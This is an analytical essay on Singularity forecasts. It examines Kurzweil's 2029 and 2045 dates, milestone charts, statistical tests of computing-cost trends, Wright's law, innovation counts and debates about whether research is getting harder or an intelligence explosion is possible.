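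Kurzweil dates the Singularity itself to 2045 and defines it as a period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Growth would still be finite but would look vertical to people without enhanced brains. He expects people to keep up by merging with their machines, partly through tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels. In a statement quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he says that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". Unlike Vinge, he thinks people can already say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

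A similar figure follows from numbers in the appendix. Around 2049, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. The world was already spending about $1 trillion a year on computation in 2005, a billion times that amount, so a year's spending at the same level in 2049 would buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

For 2045 itself, the formula gives about one-fortieth of that, a minor discrepancy on this scale. A bigger difficulty is that nothing distinguishes 2045 on the curve, so Kurzweil had to decide how large a multiple of human intelligence counts as a break in history. If he had chosen a million instead of a billion, the date would be about seven years earlier.

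Kurzweil's curve also keeps its shape through 2029, when he expects machines to reach the human level and be able to begin designing their successors. In Solomonoff's equations, this event makes progress explode, but Kurzweil's doubling time continues to shrink by about 1 percent a year. He argues that the acceleration would soon become too fast for human engineers to sustain, and that machines will take over in time to keep it going. This is possible, but it requires the work to get harder at almost exactly the rate that the designers get better.

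Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The newer book uses a lower estimate of the brain's computing power, which makes the hardware requirement easier to meet. He did not move the 2029 date for human-level AI to match, which is another sign that the date depends mainly on software.

### Milestones on a log-log chart

To show that computing is part of an older trend, Kurzweil plotted the main events of biological and technological history on a single chart. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. On his list, two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, and 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as one continuous acceleration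 from the first cells to the internet.

Kurzweil also claimed that the rate of such "paradigm shifts" is doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That total counts each whole decade at the rate reached at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 15,000 years. Either figure is hard to interpret, because nobody has defined a year's worth of progress.

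Much of the straight line follows from the way the chart is built. Each event and the one after it are both in the past, so the gap between them cannot be longer than the first event's age. An event 1,000 years ago cannot be followed by a million-year gap. This rules out nearly half of the chart before anyone chooses an event. If the compiler then names two or three events for every tenfold step in age, the points have to lie close to a line.

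The lists that Kurzweil used do have this spacing. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, had collected them and merged them into 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the internet. Except for the last pair, each milestone in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next, so the gaps range from about 35 to 75 percent of the event's age. This twofold variation is almost invisible on a chart that spans ten powers of ten.

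Such spacing could reflect real acceleration, but Modis raised the possibility in an afterthought to his own paper that it could also reflect memory. People know more about recent events and forget the less important older ones, so any list has fewer events the further back it goes. Someone had told him to add Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook was. If memory explains the pattern, a historian writing in 1900 would have produced the same straight line, with events getting closer together toward 1900.

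Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked events to suit his theory by combining fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined plot showed the same trend, with more scatter. This is a good defense against the charge of personal bias. But all the compilers lived at about the same time, so adding more lists does not correct for any general tendency to remember recent events better.

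In addition, only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent, according to Modis. He had supplied the dates for one of the others, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates.

The milestone chart would look much the same with or without a real acceleration, so it is poor evidence for one. The acceleration may still be real. The dates of fossils do not depend on anyone's memory, and world population grew faster and faster until the 1960s.

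### Modis's S-curve

Modis accepts that change has sped up but thinks it is about to slow down. Kurzweil claims that new kinds of hardware will keep replacing old ones, but Modis argues that a sequence of small S-curves forms a larger one that also levels off. In his model, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter toward its end. Ever-faster product cycles, which Kurzweil would take as a sign of acceleration, could therefore mean that a technology is nearly exhausted. In Modis's example, a loading dock worker who notices that the names on computer boxes change three times as often as before could conclude that the technology has used up about 87 percent of its potential.

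Modis also criticized Kurzweil's claim that technology was approaching the "knee of the curve", since the apparent bend in an exponential depends only on the scale of the graph. He then read the claim more generously, taking the knee to be the time when growth begins to affect society seriously. For US oil production, world population and transistors per chip, he placed that point at 7 to 13 percent of the eventual ceiling. This would leave room for another 7-fold to 14-fold increase, which is far too little for a Singularity. But he chose each knee by judgment and had to estimate the ceilings.

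Modis's ceilings are no more reliable than Kurzweil's exponentials. An S-curve he fitted to population data for 1900 to 2009 levels off this century at under 10 billion people, while one fitted to data for the past two thousand years levels off around 2700 at 1.75 trillion. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 percent of the population to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years and to grow further only after a long pause, but well over half of the world's people are now online.

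To turn the 28 milestones into a forecast, Modis had to define how much change each one brought. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. The change is then inversely proportional to the time until the next milestone, so a milestone followed by a 50-year gap brought twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap.

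He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to this series. In the exponential, each milestone brings roughly twice as much change as the last, so the time between milestones keeps halving. In the S-curve, the change per milestone peaks in the 1990s and then declines.

| Next milestones after 1995 | Exponential | S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2009 | 2033 |
| 2nd | 2015 | 2078 |
| 3rd | 2018 | 2146 |
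| 4th | 2020 | 2270 |
| 5th | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis's curve is exponential only when he counts by milestones. In calendar time it is hyperbolic, because the gaps between milestones keep halving. It predicts a new milestone every six days by 2022 and an infinite amount of change within another year. Kurzweil's straight line has the same property. If extended, it reaches infinitely many paradigm shifts at zero years before the present, which is the year the chart was drawn. Kurzweil's milestone chart therefore implies the mathematical singularity that he rejects in his appendix.

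The S-curve fitted the data only slightly better, and Modis called that a weak argument in its favor. The forecast of a slowdown depends heavily on his last three milestones, which are modern physics and electricity around 1900, DNA and the transistor around 1950, and the internet and the human genome around 1995. The gaps between them are 50 and 45 years, but if the gaps had been halving, the second would have been about 25. Kurzweil's own list includes the personal computer between the computer and the Web, which splits the long gap and keeps the acceleration going. Whether history was speeding up or slowing down at the end of the twentieth century therefore depends largely on whether the personal computer counts as a milestone.

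Twenty years after his first forecast, Modis returned to the question in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He wrote that the exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none had appeared. He still expected the next one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

The missing milestones would be strong evidence against the exponential if people agreed on what counts as a milestone. Someone who nominated the smartphone, gene editing and large language models could claim that all three had arrived roughly on time. Modis argues that the internet's importance was obvious as it spread, and nuclear energy's even earlier, so a real milestone should not need years of argument. However, he is the one judging which candidates qualify, and his own forecast depends on the result.

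### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who models long-run history, used the same 28 milestones and came to a third conclusion. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, replaced each gap with its reciprocal, the number of milestones per year, a step that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had taken in 2003. He then searched for the date that made a hyperbola fit best. The result was:

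milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

Under the equation, each gap between milestones is about half of the time left until 2029. The equation gives one milestone per thousand years around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. Korotayev concluded that the pattern is hyperbolic and that Kurzweil was wrong to call it exponential. He was puzzled that Kurzweil had printed a graph of y = 1/x a few pages after the milestone charts without noticing that the graph and the charts have the same shape.

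The fit has an R² of 0.999 over billions of years, where 1 is perfect, but a list with this spacing gives almost the same score for many different dates. R² is still about 0.999 if the logarithm of each gap is compared with the logarithm of the time left until 2000 or 2045 instead of 2029. Moving the date by a few decades makes almost no difference to points as old as the dinosaurs, so the year depends on the last few points, as it does with Stine's speed curve.

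Korotayev found further support in a list by Panov, which runs from the origin of life to the information revolution and gives a date of 2027. He also cited von Foerster's population formula, which becomes infinite at almost the same time. Panov compiled his list without using Kurzweil's, but he too was looking back from about 2000. If each gap is half of the remaining time, a list whose last gap is a few decades long always gives a date within a few decades of its last event.

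Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas asked in the title of a 2011 paper how many singularities are near, and the milestone lists alone support several answers.

| List | Curve | Date of infinite change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modis's 28 milestones | Exponential by milestone (Modis) | About 2022 |
| Modis's 28 milestones | Hyperbola (Korotayev) | 2029 |
| Panov's list | Hyperbola (Korotayev) | 2027 |
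| Modis's 28 milestones | S-curve (Modis) | None |

Korotayev reads the date as a turning point after which the pace of change will begin a long-term slowdown, and he does not expect anything to become infinite either. But the growth rate of world population began to fall more than sixty years before von Foerster's date, so a hyperbola's singular date is a poor guide to when the growth it describes will slow.

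His equation implies that, if the old pattern had continued, the next milestones would have come around 2012, 2020 and 2024, with another in late 2026 or early 2027. Nobody specified in advance what would count as a milestone.

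## Statistical tests of technology curves, 2006 to 2016

Kurzweil drew his computing chart from 49 famous machines. Between 2006 and 2016, several research teams assembled larger data sets and tested two ideas behind the Singularity dates, that the doubling time of computing has been shrinking and that past trends reliably predict future ones. They found that improvement had persisted for a very long time and through several changes of hardware. They could not determine what kind of curve it followed, and they found that even with a steady trend, any date projected twenty years ahead has a wide margin of error.

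### When rapid improvement began

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 ways of computing, from a clerk with a pencil in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. His unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He rated the earliest machines by how fast they added, later ones by formulas that include memory and multiplication, and modern ones by standard test programs. He then linked these measures into one index. After adjusting for inflation, he found that a dollar bought about 7 trillion times as much computing in 2006 as it had when people computed by hand.

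Small errors at each link could add up over such a range, so Nordhaus checked the index directly. A colleague had an ordinary PC perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this test, and 410 billion times by the index.

Nordhaus then estimated how fast the cost of computing fell in each period.

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
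| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

The break most likely came in 1944, although the years on either side fit the data about as well. The estimated rate of progress before then is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data for that period are crude. Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of a machine's performance could differ by a factor of three. But the cost of computing has fallen by a factor of more than 100 billion since the 1940s, so errors of that size could not have created the break.

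In the table, costs fell quickly after the war, then more slowly for thirty years, and then faster than ever. This does not match Kurzweil's formula, in which the doubling time shrinks steadily from 2.2 years in 1950 to 14 months in 2000. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, which would have badly misled anyone who extrapolated from the latest decade of data. A thousandfold improvement takes 32 years at the rate of 1975–1985 but only about 9 at the rate of 1985–1995.

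The timing also only partly supports the idea that new kinds of hardware drive the acceleration. The break in the 1940s coincided with the change from mechanical to electronic machines, but the fastest decade came well after the microprocessor appeared in 1971, and no new kind of hardware explains it.

The measured rate of progress also depends on what is measured. On the same 30 machines from 1998 and 1999, one set of test programs showed performance per dollar improving by 46 percent a year, doubling every 1.8 years, while another showed 27 percent a year, doubling every 2.9 years. US government statistics showed computer prices falling much more slowly than Nordhaus did, partly because they priced components and features instead of the speed of finished machines. Another reason is that computer buyers pay for more than computing, as with an $809 Dell in late 2005 that contained a $218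 processor.

None of these measures can show whether a machine is intelligent. The most recent tests in the index included a chess program and an image-recognition program, but they measured only how fast the programs ran. A computer that runs the same program twice as fast scores twice as high without being able to do anything new. Nordhaus remarked that computers were approaching the capacity of the human brain, but he took his figure for the brain's capacity from Moravec.

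### Storage, transmission and calculation

Computing speed kept improving through changes of hardware, but this might be an accident if no other technology did the same. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT therefore studied technologies for storing information, sending it and transforming it by calculation. In 2006 they published two data series for each of these three functions, one for performance and one for performance per dollar. For storage, performance means the amount of data that fits in a given volume. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century.

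Each series covers several kinds of hardware. Storage goes from punched cards to magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks, and transmission from single wires to coaxial and then optical cables. Koh and Magee kept only the devices that outperformed all earlier ones, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, and concluded that all six had grown roughly exponentially.

This is the best evidence that improvement can outlast a particular kind of hardware. The series are also partly independent, because a disk drive's capacity depends on different physics from a chip's, although faster processors make people want more storage. Using only records has a drawback, because a series of records can never fall and a long stall appears only as a gap between points.

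The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) added newer processors to Koh and Magee's data on speed per dollar and found that the exponential trend had continued. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that short stretches of a noisy exponential often look like S-curves, but that the apparent flattening does not last. This is a good reason not to announce the end of a trend after a few slow years, but it does not rule out a real ceiling later.

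### Three curves through the same records

Koh and Magee assumed that the growth rate was constant. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that assumption on the same six series. They fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case. If y is performance, every curve in the family satisfies:

dy/dt = βy^(1−λ)

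β sets the speed of growth and λ sets its shape. If λ is 0, y grows exponentially. If λ is negative, y becomes infinite at a finite date. When λ is −1, the right-hand side becomes βy², which gives the equation behind Solomonoff's speed explosion. They also allowed for correlation between successive records, since a technology ahead of its trend one year is likely to be ahead the next.

In all six series, λ was negative by a statistically significant amount. Doubling times had shrunk, and a plain exponential did not fit.

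The fitted curves all go vertical, which would seem to support a Singularity, but the date at which they do so is extremely sensitive to λ. In this family of curves, the doubling time falls by a constant 0.69 × |λ| years each year. For a technology that now doubles every three years, the doubling time reaches zero in 43 years if λ is −0.1 and in 87 years if λ is −0.05. Nagy and colleagues found the uncertainties "much too large to enable any meaningful timing" of these dates.

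Two other curves, neither of which ever becomes infinite, fitted about as well: Kurzweil's double exponential, and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break, the kind of history Nordhaus described. The team compared the curves using a score that favors a close fit and penalizes extra adjustable parameters. Compared with the hyperbola-like family, the two-piece curve scored better on five of the six series and the double exponential scored worse on four, but the differences were too small to show which curve was best.

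The three curves nearly coincide where there are data but diverge widely afterward, so the choice among them matters far more for the future than for the past. If growth sped up once, in the middle of the twentieth century, and has been steady since, the old records make the whole series look superexponential even though the doubling time is no longer shrinking. Under a double exponential, it is still shrinking.

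The two-piece curve is not a safe basis for prediction either. The team pointed out that if the growth rate has changed once, it can change again. Since infinite performance is physically impossible, they also took the acceleration as a reason to ask whether the trends could be sustained, which is nearly the opposite of Kurzweil's conclusion.

### Error bars for a date

All these curves describe the past, and a curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each technology, they picked a past year and forecast later costs using only the six years of data up to then. They repeated this for every possible starting year and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

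Their forecasts treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock. The usual method, drawing a straight line through the data, assumes that a technology returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, it starts the next year from wherever the bad year left it, so the shocks accumulate. If σ is the typical size of a shock, the variance of the forecast error is:

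σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is how many years ahead the forecast goes and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The second comes from getting the drift slightly wrong. That mistake has a variance of σ²/m and is multiplied by τ years, so the variance is multiplied by τ².

In 38 years of data on the cost of a transistor, for example, μ was −0.50, which means the cost halved about every 17 months, and σ was 0.24. Twenty more years at that rate would cut the cost about 22,000-fold. With 37 past changes, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.24 × √(20 + 400/37), or 1.33. Two standard deviations, which cover about 95 percent of outcomes, equal a factor of 14 in either direction.

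In the tests, however, the squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this correlation and chose its strength to match the errors. This correction raises the factor for transistors from 14 to 37. The table applies the correction to transistors and to DRAM, the main type of computer memory. The last row shows when each technology could plausibly reach the level that its central forecast reaches in 20 years.

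| | Transistors | DRAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift (μ) and shock size (σ) | −0.50 and 0.24 | −0.45 and 0.38 |
| Central forecast for 20 years | 22,000 times cheaper | 8,100 times cheaper |
| 95% range for 20 years | 590 to 820,000 times | 25 to 2.6 million times |
| 95% range for reaching the threshold | 14 to 30 years | 11 to 42 years |

The late side of each range is longer because a delayed technology has more time to encounter further shocks. For transistors, the range of dates is about 16 years wide. Carlsmith's 10,000-fold range for the brain's computing power spreads the date by about 18 years at the same rate of improvement. So even if the trend continues, ordinary fluctuations around it can make the date almost as uncertain as not knowing the brain's computing power does.

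Technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks, so a faster trend helps less than one might expect. Across the 53 technologies, σ was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly improvement. Transistors had unusually small shocks for their rate of improvement.

The formula also gives an error range for Moore's 1965 forecast of 65,000 components per chip in 1975. His data ended in 1964, eleven years before the target year. If he had five yearly changes to work from, and the number of components per chip was as noisy as the cost of a transistor, the standard deviation is 0.24 × √(11 + 121/5), or 1.42. Even without the correction for correlated shocks, the 95 percent range would have been about 3,800 to 1.1 million. The actual number was much closer to his forecast than the data alone gave reason to expect. Moore may have been lucky, but he also knew what his company and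 its competitors could build.

These ranges are probably too narrow for a Singularity forecast. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They could do that only in hindsight. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956 and the first practical solar cells went into orbit in 1958, and nobody then could have known that only solar power, of the two, would qualify for the test.

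At horizons beyond 11 years, progress also seemed to tend to be slower than forecast, though there are few data that far ahead. The tests did not directly address Kurzweil's accelerating curve, and most of the series have only 15 or 20 points, too few to reveal a slowly shrinking doubling time. Farmer and Lafond noted that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation for computers only over periods of 50 years or less.

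### Improvement with time or with production

A trend line has only the calendar on its horizontal axis, as if technology improved simply because time passed. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that costs depend on experience instead. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

cost = a × Q^(−w)

Here Q is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and w measures how quickly people learn.

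The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. If Q grows in proportion to e^(gt), then Wright's formula makes cost proportional to e^(−wgt), so cost falls exponentially with time, as Moore's law predicts. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out long before anyone tested it on a large scale. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that real production followed this pattern closely enough for the two laws to forecast almost equally well. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the errors of the two methods nearly always had the same sign and a similar size.

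Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if investment slowed and production stopped growing. Suppose the total number of chips ever made has doubled every year, and each doubling has cut the cost by 30 percent. Half of all chips are then less than a year old. If manufacturers hold annual output at that level from now on, the total takes two years to double, four more to double again, and eight more to double a third time.

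| Years after output stops growing | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 49% | 70% |
| 6 | 12% | 49% |
| 14 | 0.7% | 34% |

Moore's law and Wright's law both fitted the earlier data perfectly, but their forecasts differ by a factor of 50 after 14 years. If production stopped, Wright's law would predict no further improvement, while Moore's law would still predict the same yearly gains.

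A close fit between cost and production does not prove that production causes the improvement. Cheaper chips sell better, so falling costs may drive up production. If causation runs entirely that way, subsidizing more factories would not make chips improve faster. If production does drive improvement, as Wright's law holds, anyone who dates the Singularity from a hardware trend is also forecasting chip sales, and a surge in demand could bring the date forward.

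## Complexity, research effort and economic growth, 2005 to 2021

Cheaper computing leads to a Singularity only if it speeds up other things, such as science, medicine, manufacturing and the design of intelligent machines. A chart of chip performance cannot show whether it does. ITIF (2013), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, pointed out that economic value is far from linear in processing power, since extra power sometimes adds almost nothing and sometimes a great deal. Between 2005 and 2021, critics looked for more direct evidence in the numbers of inventions and researchers and in economic output.

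### Innovations per person

The physicist Jonathan Huebner had noticed that promised advances kept arriving late, and he wondered whether technology was approaching a limit. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) took 7,198 events since the Middle Ages from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided each year's count by world population. He reasoned that if every invention makes people better at inventing, the number per person should grow exponentially, but if technology has a limit, the number should follow a bell curve that peaks about halfway to that limit.

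The bell curve fitted better, peaking in 1873 at about 16 innovations a year per billion people. Huebner estimated from the area under the curve that by 2004 humanity had developed 85 percent of the technology that would ever be economically feasible. He projected that the rate of innovation would fall below the highest rate of the Dark Ages by 2024, and that 95 percent of feasible technology would be developed by 2038.

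The world as a whole still produced more innovations in 2000 than in 1873. Multiplying Huebner's formula by world population gives about 21 in 1873, 41 in 1980 and 36 in 2000. The number per person fell mainly because population more than quadrupled. In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, Modis (2005) argued that the people who produce innovations had become a smaller share of the world's population. Huebner had anticipated this objection by also counting US patents per US resident, which peaked in 1916.

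Huebner's 85 percent figure is less well supported than the decline itself, because the area under a bell curve is always finite, so anyone who fits one will find a limit. Huebner also suggested that people might instead be reaching the limits of the human brain, and that artificial intelligence could raise the rate of innovation again.

*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) reports that Kurzweil dismissed the list of events as arbitrary. His objection is odd, because he had used similar lists to argue that history was accelerating. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Huebner's figures correlate closely (0.865) with an independent set by the political scientist Charles Murray. But historians may share the same blind spots, and a book can list only so many events per decade, however many people are alive.

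John Smart, who ran the Acceleration Studies Foundation and expected a Singularity between 2040 and 2080, replied that Huebner's patent data stopped in 1999, when the rate was back to 75 percent of its peak, and that newer figures brought it to 95 percent, as Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting*. This recovery weakens the case for a lasting decline, although changes in patent law make any comparison across a century doubtful.

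Smart also argued that progress had moved "under the hood". A modern car depends on a lot of computation in its design, supply chain and assembly, and no historian lists each improvement as an invention. Huebner answered that a change too small for historians of technology to notice is probably minor. Many small changes can add up to a large one, but the effect should then appear in other measures, such as output per worker.

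### One lifetime against another

In *Singular Simplicity*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) made a similar argument from his family's experience rather than from counts. He claimed that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, and they less than his grandparents. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to information technology and the birth-control pill.

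The comparison depends on which inventions a person remembers and how much weight they give each one. One reader commented that he had at first agreed with Nordmann, but changed his mind after listing the changes since about 1957. Nordmann underrated medical progress. He wrote that deaths from stroke continued "practically unabated", but the age-adjusted US death rate from stroke had fallen by about three-quarters since 1950.

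Nordmann's better argument is that Moore's law describes chips, but enthusiasts applied the same growth to biology, medicine and the study of the mind. He gave the example of devices that let people send signals from their brains to a computer. Their rate rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and some people concluded that they would be as fast as speech by 2020. He thought this ignored the intense concentration that every bit required.

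The forecast set too early a date, but Nordmann was too pessimistic. In 2023 two research teams reported in *Nature* that implants had decoded paralyzed volunteers' attempts to speak at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. The teams used better electrodes and better software for interpreting the signals, and putting more transistors on a chip does not guarantee either.

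*IEEE Spectrum* also asked Gordon Moore about the Singularity for the same issue. He called himself a skeptic, doubted that it would happen, at least for a long time, and said he did not know why he felt that way. He suggested that human evolution had produced much more than intellect, including hands that can manipulate things, and he did not see how machines would close the whole gap. This is not a strong argument against an intelligence explosion, which requires machines that can design better machines, not a complete copy of a person. Moore's expertise in making chips gave him no special insight into what people would eventually do with them.

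Vinge replied to Nordmann that using trends to make outright forecasts invited embarrassment. He thought the growth of computer hardware at least made a Singularity possible, and he stood by his 1993 deadline of 2030.

### Moore's curse

In *Moore's Curse*, a 2015 column in *IEEE Spectrum*, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil argued that the success of microchips had given people false expectations about other technologies, most of which improve by only a few percent a year. He noted that American corn yields had risen by about 2 percent a year since 1950, and the efficiency of steam turbines by about 1.5 percent a year over the twentieth century. Over forty years, growth of 2 percent a year slightly more than doubles a quantity, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about a million.

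Smil also used Stine's favorite example, the speed of travel. The speed of an intercontinental journey rose by 5.6 percent a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958. It has hardly risen since, apart from the years when Concorde flew.

Smil thinks slower innovation is a return to normal after an exceptional period. As American Affairs describes his view, the scientific method gave the nineteenth and twentieth centuries a one-time boost by revealing the basics of physics, chemistry and biology, and in that sense the Singularity has already happened.

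The cost of reading a genome has at times fallen faster than the cost of computing, and many of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies also became exponentially cheaper, though usually much more slowly than transistors. Smil's figures are a good reason not to apply the growth rate of chips to batteries or medicine. They are weaker evidence against the runaway step, because human researchers produced all the slow improvements he describes, and people who expect a Singularity think machines will take over the research.

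### The complexity brake

Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves doubted that people could build such machines by 2045. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published by *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, they argued that software for human-level intelligence would require a scientific understanding of how people think, and that this understanding does not accelerate. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they discover more details to explain, have to specialize more, and develop more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

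They thought a complete map of the brain's connections would not be enough, because researchers would also need to know how billions of neurons interact and change. They expected AI to meet the same obstacle, and noted that an excellent chess program could not use its skill to play any other game.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. To counter the claim that software improves slowly, he cited a benchmark problem in production planning. Solving it would have taken 82 years in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

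Kurzweil also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because its design has to fit in the genome. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of data, which would compress to about 50 million because much of it repeats. He assigned half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain, which is less than the size of many commercial programs. The brain contains far more detail than this, but he thought most of it came from repeating the same patterns and from learning.

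Neither reply fully answers the objection. The planning problem was precisely defined and anyone could check an answer, so programmers always knew whether a new method was better. And a short description may still be hard to find or understand. The genome produces a brain only inside a living cell, depends heavily on that cell's chemistry, and took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

A weaker part of Allen and Greaves's argument was the assumption that engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it. Engineers can avoid this requirement by building systems that learn from examples, an approach Moravec had already favored for large programs in 1998. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm, though it trained separately for each game. Engineers later built language models without an agreed theory of how people use language.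 The complexity brake is therefore a serious problem for Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain's design, but a much smaller one for systems that learn.

### Eighteen times the researchers

Economists later measured how much harder one kind of progress had become. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple identity:

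growth rate = research productivity × research effort

For chips, the growth rate is that of Moore's law, about 35 percent a year. The paper measures research effort by adding up the research spending of companies that make chips and chip-making equipment, then dividing the total by the wage of highly educated workers. This converts dollars into an equivalent number of researchers, so a pay raise is not counted as extra research.

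"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18. The amount of research done in 1971 increased transistor counts by 35 percent a year then, but the same amount would have increased them by only about 2 percent a year in 2014.

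Growth stayed steady because companies kept hiring more researchers. The growth rate is constant when research effort rises as fast as research productivity falls, in this case by about 7 percent a year. Steady exponential growth is therefore not evidence that progress is getting easier, or even staying equally hard. This fits the objection Hanson raised in 1998.

The estimate is rough because chip companies also did research on speed, power use and other products. If those goals took a growing share of the budget, the decline in productivity would be smaller than it appears. But an 18-fold change is large enough that productivity would have fallen even if the estimate were well off. The team also found declines in other fields, including agriculture and medicine. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

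Doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21 doublings, so each one took about 14 percent more research than the last. If the number of researchers stopped growing, each doubling would take about 14 percent longer than the one before, and a thousandfold improvement would take nearly 40 years instead of 20.

### Harder problems and faster researchers

In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), the novelist and futurist Ramez Naam accepted that people could in principle build a smarter-than-human machine, but argued that if each gain in intelligence is harder than the last, self-improvement need not lead to an intelligence explosion. He debated the question with the journalist George Dvorsky, who took the danger of such an explosion seriously. In 2026 Naam looked in data on AI for signs of an intelligence explosion.

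Dvorsky and Naam, in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, disagreed partly about what a vast increase in computing power would achieve. Naam pointed to NP-hard problems, a class for which exponentially more computing brings only something like linear progress. For example, a program might look for the best combination of items by checking every possible selection. Each extra item doubles the number of selections, so a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only ten more items. Naam also mentioned drug development, where the number of new drugs per dollar of research has fallen exponentially. Researchers call this "Eroom's law", from "Moore" spelled backward.

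Dvorsky answered that nobody expected intelligence to become infinite, and that it only had to reach a very high level in a short time. He added that a collection of narrow but powerful systems could do great damage without general intelligence. He thought running many processors in parallel might make up for a shortage of computing power, but he was undecided about how fast a take-off would be.

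Running a program that checks every selection of items on a million processors would let it handle only about twenty more items in the same time. But NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and engineers usually accept a good answer instead of a perfect one. Nobody has shown that designing a better mind is NP-hard.

Naam also argued that corporations already have superhuman abilities and use them to grow, yet none has achieved runaway growth. The comparison is useful but limited, because a corporation cannot copy its best engineer a million times or make her think faster.

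Runaway progress requires research effort to grow faster than the difficulty of the next step. Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, works through a case based on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. Each tenth of a step takes twice as many inventors as the last, but provides enough energy to build ten times as many robot inventors. Each tenth of a step therefore takes a fifth as long as the one before. If the first takes a century, the next three take twenty years, four years and less than one year.

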